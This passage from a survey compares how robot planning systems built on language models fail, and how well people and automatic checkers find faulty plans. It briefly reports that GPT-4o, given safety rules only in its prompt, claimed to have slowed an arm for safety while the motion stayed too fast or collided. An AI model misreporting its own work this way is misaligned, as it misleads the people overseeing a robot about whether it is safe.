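A person can make a robot's plan invalid by undoing its work partway through. In *PLanAR*, Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Franka arm that had to put three fruits in a bowl. In each trial, somebody took the second fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table.

The trial compared three versions. In the first, a vision-language model wrote the list of actions itself. In the second, the model wrote a PDDL problem and a symbolic planner solved it. These two did about equally badly because both continued as if the robot were still holding the fruit when it was not. The third version, PLanAR, also used the planner, but a vision-language model checked the camera image against each action's preconditions before the action and against its expected effects afterwards. PLanAR detected that the fruit was missing, made a new plan and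 completed the task. The formal plan was useful in this trial mainly because it specified what the camera image should show after each step.

PLanAR's checker has to judge from a picture whether the facts are true, which it can get wrong, whereas VAL only tests a plan against the stated facts. Guo and colleagues ran a sorting task 20 times with each of several models on a UR5e arm. They also tested the models' judgements separately on 61 situations recorded during earlier runs.

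| Model | Action checks judged correctly | Sorting task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a separate object detector | 98% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, with a separate object detector | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2, with a separate object detector | 58% | 0% |

A common mistake was to report an empty gripper when the robot was holding the object. Sorting three objects takes six checks. If errors are independent, a checker that is right 90% of the time has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of getting all six right. At GPT-5.2's rate of 58%, the chance is about 4%. Gemini 3 Pro judged actions well but often located objects badly, and replacing its object detection raised its success from 2 runs in 20 to 14 in 20.

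Newer models still misjudge such scenes. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with up to ten steps, GPT-6 Astra recognised 71% of finished steps and 86% of unfinished ones from images. Mistaking a finished step for an unfinished one makes the robot repeat it needlessly, but missing a failure can spoil every later step.

Checking also takes time. The sorting task took Gemini 3 Flash more than five minutes on average. Guo and colleagues suggest checking less often when the steps are independent, as in sorting, and after every action when later steps depend on earlier ones. With the checks switched off, block stacking never succeeded when there was one disturbance.

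### Planners and vision-language-action models

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons between a symbolic planner and a trained robot model on physical robots. In its system, a vision-language model takes one pair of images and writes a goal, such as On(crackers, tray). A symbolic planner proposes sequences of actions, and a motion planner searches for grasps, positions and paths that make one of these sequences physically possible. The arm then carries out the whole plan without taking new images.

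In one scene, a soda can blocked every grasp on a packet of crackers. The shortest plan, picking up the packet, failed the geometric test, so the system chose a longer plan that moved the can first. No one had to define a fact such as "blocked" because the geometric test detected the obstruction.

The trials compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. On physical robots, TiPToP succeeded in 70 of 115 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 36. TiPToP led by 42 to 27 in the 75 attempts run by an outside team, and by 28 to 9 in the 40 run by its developers. The wider gap in the developers' trials may not reflect bias, since their scenes included more multi-step tasks, which suit a planner, but the outside team's figures are safer to rely on.

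TiPToP did best when the robot had to work out which object an instruction meant. On the eight scenes that tested this, it succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, while π0.5-DROID, the trained model, succeeded in 10. π0.5-DROID did better when a grasp failed. It put red cubes on a plate in all five attempts, while TiPToP did so in one, because TiPToP can't detect a failed grasp and try again. PLanAR's developers found the same weakness when they took a fruit from TiPToP's gripper and it finished with two of the three fruits in the bowl.

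The formal system was also quicker to adapt than its reputation suggests. Shen and colleagues moved it to a different arm within a few hours, and adding a skill for wiping a whiteboard took less than a day. The German team needed about as long for Valdemar, although that move involved a bigger change of task. However, Guo and colleagues report that building a reliable domain model took repeated rounds of correction.

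TiPToP did much worse in the simulated tasks in *LADDER*, where it succeeded only 9.4% of the time and found no plan for about half of the required steps. It almost never completed tasks such as "first put the carrot on the plate, then on the towel". TiPToP's goals list which surface each object should end up on, so they probably leave out the stop at the plate. GPT-6 Astra, which chose one robot function at a time without a formal plan, completed 72% of the tasks with such intermediate stops and 62% of all tasks.

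Symbolic structure can also guide a trained model. *NS-VLA* (2026) builds a plan of named steps into a vision-language-action model, which moves to the next step only when the gripper's state shows that the last one is done. On a physical myCobot arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, compared with 40 for a model without this structure. Both models attempted the same ten tasks ten times each, so this comparison is much more reliable than the one on Spot.

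*LADDER* also reports physical trials of this division of labour. Trained robot models given the whole instruction for a multi-step task succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on a WidowX arm and 5.6% on a Franka. When a vision-language model split the instruction into steps and passed them on one at a time, success rose to between 31% and 58%. The system used plain-text steps and no symbolic planner, so dividing the task produced a large gain even without formal guarantees.

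A *task graph*, a more formal way to divide a task, is a diagram of steps, each listing what must be true before it starts and what should be true afterwards. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for tasks such as handling surgical instruments. In trials on a real robot, Chavan and colleagues tested only whether the trained model put things in the right place. It succeeded in 25 of 25 attempts when a ring drawn on the camera image marked the target, and in 20 of 25 without the ring. In all five failures, it chose the wrong container. They have not yet tested the complete system, so these results don't show whether the graph helps.

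### Failures that a plan checker can't repair

Shen and colleagues traced the causes of all 55 failures in a separate set of 173 trials. Bad grasps caused 31, and errors in the estimated shapes of objects caused 13. TiPToP models each object as a simple shape without hollows, so its model of a banana is much fatter than the real one. The vision-language model misidentified or mislocated objects in six cases, and the planner ran out of time in five. Checking the finished plans would have prevented none of these failures, because a symbolic planner had already made the plans valid.

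Systems without a symbolic planner leave more errors for a checker to find, but perhaps not many more on simple tasks. In *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025), trained language models produced feasible plans more than 90% of the time on physical robots, with execution success rates above 70%. In the coloured-block trials in *Verify2Act* (2026), 93% to 100% of the executed plans would have reached the goal if every movement had worked. Incorrect plans could therefore have caused at most 7% of those attempts to fail.

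*LADDER* separates the two kinds of failure most clearly, though only in simulation. The simulator gave one version the correct steps and perfect information about when each was finished. The trained robot model still completed fewer than 30% of the tasks, often because it failed to reach or grasp the object.

Some planning failures still occur when a system uses a planner. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) found that a system with a planner beat a model that planned alone by 17.5% on average. It also reports valid plans for the wrong goal, such as moving an object to a plate when the instruction named the cutting board, mostly when the model planned alone.

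The most useful repair depends on what causes the failures. TiPToP succeeded in 118 of its 173 traced trials, or 68%. Eliminating every failure of the planner and the vision-language model would raise that to 75% at most, while eliminating bad grasps could raise it to 86%.

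## Studies of whether people and automatic checkers find faulty plans

A readable plan makes a robot safer only if someone or something finds the faults in it. Researchers have catalogued the faults in robot programs written by language models, but they have done far less to measure how often people notice them. Most experiments on human readers used formal rules, planning puzzles or software assistants instead of robot code.

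### Faults in generated robot programs

*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) presents RoboEval, an early benchmark of 16 errands for a robot in an office or home, each worded in five ways. Five language models wrote 50 programs for every wording. A simulator that tracked only facts such as where the robot was and what it was holding ran each program from several starting situations. A hand-written test for each errand then checked whether the robot had done the right things in the right order.

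Some faulty programs stopped with ordinary Python errors. Others attempted something impossible, such as picking up a second object while already holding one or driving to a room that didn't exist. Invented places and objects made up about a third of the impossible actions in GPT-3.5's programs and four-fifths of those in StarCoder's. The remaining faulty programs ran to the end but did the wrong thing.

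The instruction that failed most often was "come back and tell me". Many programs never saved the robot's starting position, so the robot could not return there and gave its answer in the wrong place. Some models guessed a destination, and in an errand about grilled cheese they sent the robot to a kitchen that the request had not mentioned. To find the fault, a reader has to notice that a line is missing, as in the mug program that never opens the cupboard.

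In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) asked ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 to program a UR5 arm to pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put it back. Each model made ten attempts, all of which failed. The programs often replaced the dimensions given in the prompt with invented ones. One program called the pouring function correctly, then lowered the cylinder over the beaker and released it. Telling the models to treat the supplied information as fact did not help. They did better when the request repeated the constraints and the models were given a function that looked up the dimensions. LLaMA-2 then completed four attempts, ChatGPT six and Bard seven or eight (the paper gives both figures).

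Those models are obsolete. In a later comparison in *ROBO-INSTRUCT* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4.5 passed about 88% of RoboEval's tests, and current models would probably do better. But the faults that disappear first may be the ones that are easy to detect. When Hu, Guha and colleagues trained a small model on programs that a simulator had checked, the share of its programs that stopped with an error fell from 38% to 17%. The share that ran without an error but failed the task fell less, from about 22% to 17%, judging by the published pass rates.

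They also give an example of a fault that is hard to see by reading. This is an invented version that follows their description.

```python
# bring the toys to the living room.
for room in other_rooms:
    go_to(room)
    if is_in_room("toy"):
        pick("toy")
        go_to("living room")
        if not is_in_room("toy"):
            place("toy")
```

The robot brings a toy from the bedroom and puts it down. It then brings one from the hall, but the living room already contains a toy, so the last condition is false and the robot keeps holding the second toy. In the next room with a toy, it tries to pick up another with its hand full, and the program fails. In a home with toys in only two other rooms, the program finishes without an error, but the robot is still holding the second toy.

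Hu, Guha and colleagues suggest that people would not easily spot this fault, but did not test this with any readers. Their software found it by running the program in many small simulated worlds, deciding at random during each run whether each room contained a toy. A person reading the code would have to follow the loop through at least two rounds to see the fault, and most readers probably stop after one.

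### Checking the motion instead of the code

Even a program with correct logic can move a robot arm dangerously. *RoboCritics* presents a system that checks the arm's path for users without robotics training. The user types a request, GPT-4o writes a program, and the program runs in simulation. Five checks, called "critics", then examine the simulated movement.

| Check | What triggers a warning or an error |
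|---|---|
| Joint speed | A part of the arm moves faster than a recommended speed of 1 metre per second, or faster than the robot's maximum |
| Collision | The gripper comes too close to an object or overlaps it |
| Gripper pose | The gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, so that it could spear someone |
| Pinch points | Parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand |
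| Use of space | The movement takes up more than half of the permitted workspace, or leaves it |

Each warning comes with an explanation and a suggested remedy. If the user presses a "Fix" button, the message goes to the language model, which rewrites the program and shows the new version.

Eighteen people aged 19 to 68 tried the system, which was connected to a UR3e arm. Nine had the checks, and nine had a baseline interface with the same chat, code and simulation but no checks. Participants had ten minutes for each of three tasks: recycling, sorting apples by ripeness and preparing breakfast. Every finished program received two points for each check it passed, one for a warning and none for an error, up to ten points.

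| Task | Average score with the checks | Average score without them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.8 | 5.6 | 0.026 |
| Sorting apples | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.22 |

RoboCritics concludes that the checks reduced safety violations and improved the quality of execution. The differences all point that way, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The same checks produced both the warnings and the scores, so one group could see what its programs would be graded on. A difference of about one point amounts to turning a single warning into a pass. None of the differences would be significant at 0.017, the threshold after a standard correction for testing three tasks. The score also combines safety with efficient use of space, and it doesn't measure whether the robot made breakfast. Gripper problems on the physical arm kept participants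 from seeing the tasks carried out in full.

The interviews show that the checks changed how people verified their programs. Participants paid most attention to collisions, joint speed and use of space. One ignored joint speed, assuming the robot would work behind a barrier. Another left the checks until the task was nearly done, treating them as fine-tuning. A third used the checks in place of reading the program, and admitted to not really analysing the fixes and simply pressing the buttons again if something was still wrong. Some participants did learn from the corrections, for example that changing a number in the code changes how the arm moves.

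Another experiment tested whether the checks need to be separate software. In one version, GPT-4o's prompt included the rules and an instruction to revise any code that might break them. In the other, the external checks examined the simulated movement and returned the results to the model. Both versions allowed up to five attempts per task.

| Task | Score with rules in the prompt | Score with external checks |
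|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting apples | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |

With the rules in its prompt, the model stopped after two or three attempts because it classified its program as safe. It often reported reducing the speed for safety when the resulting movement was still too fast or led to a collision. With the external checks, it used all five attempts every time, and some problems remained, including pinch points, which neither version could resolve. The comparison covered only three tasks, and the scores again come from the checks themselves. The result is nevertheless consistent with the trials in which a language model had information about its robots' skills but issued unsafe commands that a conventional program caught.

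### Which readers, and which faults

*RoboCritics* describes generated robot code as opaque and hard for novices to verify, while Liang and colleagues and Song and colleagues call it interpretable. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the reader. Someone who knows Python can see that a program opens the gripper before reaching the shelf, but a care worker who has never programmed probably can't. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), a study of general programming, found that even people who are learning to program struggle to understand code from language models. The RoboCritics experiment did not test how well its participants understood the code.

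Expertise helps much less with faults in the movement. A line such as `move_to(0.3, 0.2, 0.1)` gives the gripper's destination, but the elbow's speed on the way depends on the arm's starting position and the software that calculates the joint angles, neither of which is in the program. Industrial code has the same problem. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes programs for ABB robots that looked plausible as text but failed in simulation because a target was out of reach, an object was released at a bad angle or position, or a recovery movement was unsafe.

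RoboCritics claims that collisions and excessive speeds emerge in motion, beyond what checks of the code can capture. This is therefore mostly right, but slightly too strong, because an engineer would notice a speed setting that is ten times too high. Programmers can find errors of logic by reading the code, but the code is close to opaque for everyone when the hazard is in the path of the arm.

### Experiments with human readers

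There seems to be no published experiment that measured how many faults people find in robot programs written by a language model when some of the programs have known faults. Experiments on related kinds of plans give some idea of what such a study might show.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether every plan that obeyed each set would win the game. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can include times and measurements. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half the sets guaranteed a win, so a person who approved everything would have scored about 50%.

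Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid rules but wrong about rules that allowed the robots to lose, and they were almost equally confident in both right and wrong answers. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

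This task is harder than checking one plan, because the reader has to consider every plan the rules permit. It is a good stand-in for reviewing a domain model or a safety rule, which somebody has to do before people can rely much on a symbolic planner's guarantee. People can also misread short formulas. In earlier research that Siu and colleagues review, students and researchers familiar with temporal logic misread operators such as "eventually" and "until", which both appear in the formula for delivering a pen after a drink or an apple.

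People do better with a single plan in plain language. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. They correctly judged 88% of a symbolic planner's plans and 76% of GPT-4o's. This difference is weak evidence about which plans are clearer. All of the planner's plans were correct and only half of GPT-4o's were, so anyone inclined to accept plans would score higher on the planner's.

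Accuracy rose to 88% when each of GPT-4o's plans came with an explanation. But the researchers wrote these explanations by hand and said in each one whether the plan was correct. About one answer in eight was wrong even though the participant had just read the right one. A robot's own explanation would not be guaranteed to be correct.

In another version, participants could ask GPT-4o to rewrite a plan, starting from a step they chose. Their accuracy was 69% and their trust rose slightly, though neither difference from the plain version was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume that a revised plan has been corrected. That would be a serious problem for interfaces that invite users to keep asking for changes, but 30 participants judging two plans each are too few to tell whether people do this.

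*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment, found similar results among 248 people who used a software agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors. It did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was right, and He and colleagues think plausible but wrong plans misled them. Involvement also increased mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and sometimes made a plan worse. None of the tasks involved a robot. Robot plans are harder to judge because the user also has to imagine the movement.

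Roboticists often present plans as behaviour trees, diagrams of conditions and actions that the robot works through repeatedly. In *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), practitioners report that these trees are easier to understand than state machines, an older kind of diagram, and help colleagues with different technical backgrounds talk to each other. But one respondent said the trees take a while to get used to and can be intimidating when large. These are opinions, and nobody tested whether the respondents could predict what a robot would do.

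In *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018), ordinary users built behaviour trees with different kinds of movement command. Users who specified every waypoint found the robot predictable but the work tedious. Users whose commands described movements relative to something else often could not predict what the robot would do or why. All of them had a tree to read, so the difference came from the commands in it. The more flexible commands saved work but made the tree less informative.

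Showing people the movement may therefore help more than improving the text. Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, built an interface in which GPT-5.1 writes a plan for two robot arms and the user can play it step by step in a physics simulation, to see, for instance, whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin falls in or drops off the side. Users can also expand a high-level step such as "pick" into its smaller movements and edit the numbers. The 35 participants felt more in control and found the robot more transparent than with an interface that hid the plan. The experiments on trust are a reason to measure separately whether users find the robot transparent and whether they can find its faults.

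### What automatic checkers can see

Software doesn't tire of reading, but each checker is limited to the information it receives.

| What the checker examines | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Forbidden commands, undefined names, contradictions with a written specification | Anything that depends on the actual room |
| Symbolic preconditions | An invented room, a second toy in a full hand, a closed cupboard | Wrong goals, missing rules, unsafe movements |
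| Simulated motion | Collisions, excessive speed, targets out of reach | Differences between the simulated scene and the real one |
| Live execution | A locked door, a failed grasp that the robot can sense | Mistakes that trigger no error, and damage already done |

The screen that rejects `exec` and import statements simply checks the text. Checking preconditions requires a domain model or a simulator with equivalent rules. Either would catch the fault in the toy program if the test home had enough toys.

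Live execution is the only one of these checks that takes place in the real room. *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) describes a system in which a program runs until a robot function reports an error or a person interrupts. The language model then receives a record of what the robot has done and writes a recovery program. If one conference room is locked during a search for a backpack, the robot goes on to the remaining rooms without searching the earlier ones again. But a robot told to return books to "where they belong" may carry them all to the wrong room without triggering an error. Only a person watching would stop it, as the user did who pressed the emergency stop before an arm hit a table.

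Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, combine several of these checks. A language model writes a specification of the task and a program, and a logic solver tests whether the program satisfies the specification. (The same model writes both, so a misunderstanding of the request can pass this test.) The system then goes through the skills in the program one at a time and calculates

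confidence = CSC × LC.

CSC measures how plausible the skill is in the current situation, according to a language model. LC is 1 if a symbolic planner classifies the skill as feasible given the known facts, and 0 otherwise. When the confidence is too low, the system generates a short exploratory program, such as one that tests whether a drawer is locked. It checks that program in the same way, runs it and uses the result to correct the original program.

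Ahn and colleagues compared this system with plain code as policies and with two simpler checkers on four types of simulated task. The table shows results averaged across the task types. The last column is also averaged across three settings in which the robot lacked some of the facts.

| Check before the task program runs | Success with all relevant facts | Success with facts missing |
|---|---|---|
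| None | 73% | 23% |
| Logic solver tests the program | 79% | 25% |
| Language model reviews the program text | 85% | 34% |
| Full system, with exploration | 86% | 63% |

When the robot had all the facts, having a language model review the text worked almost as well as the full system. When facts were missing, the full system did much better because it could find information that rereading the text can't provide, such as whether a drawer is locked.

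The difference was larger on a physical Franka arm with incomplete information. Plain generated code and code reviewed by a language model each succeeded in 10.6% of attempts, while the full system succeeded in 57.5%. Ahn and colleagues also counted irreversible actions, which ruin the task. There were 53 with plain code, 29 with reviewed code and seven with the full system. The review caused more programs to fail with compile errors, because the reviewing model reported nonexistent problems in code it could not test. Some of the drop from 53 to 29 may therefore come from programs that never moved the arm.

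In many of the full system's remaining failures, the arm did not press a light switch accurately enough, which no check of the code would prevent. The system also used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. In simulation, the benefit persisted with the stronger o3, whose success on long tasks with missing facts rose from 45% to 75%.

Few of these studies measure false alarms, the good plans that a checker rejects. Ahn and colleagues report no such rate, and the RoboCritics team has not compared its warnings with experts' judgements. The RoboCritics collision check encloses the gripper and the objects in simple boxes, so it can flag a harmless movement past a corner. It examines only the gripper, so it can miss an elbow that hits a shelf. One participant's robot got stuck because the automatic fix kept it away from an object that it should have moved above. Rosa and colleagues counted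 false alarms and missed faults for their critic of planning files, which misclassified nearly half of a small sample, including both good and bad files.

False alarms matter more as plans get better, because they make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and a checker catches 45 of them but also rejects 10% of the good plans. It then raises 140 alarms, of which 95 are false. If only ten of the 1,000 plans were faulty and the checker caught nine, 99 of its 108 alarms would be false, and a user who ignored them would usually be right. *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool tested with 12 people, lets users control how flexibly it applies their rules. This can reduce the number of good plans it rejects, but users may also loosen a rule that would have caught a real fault.
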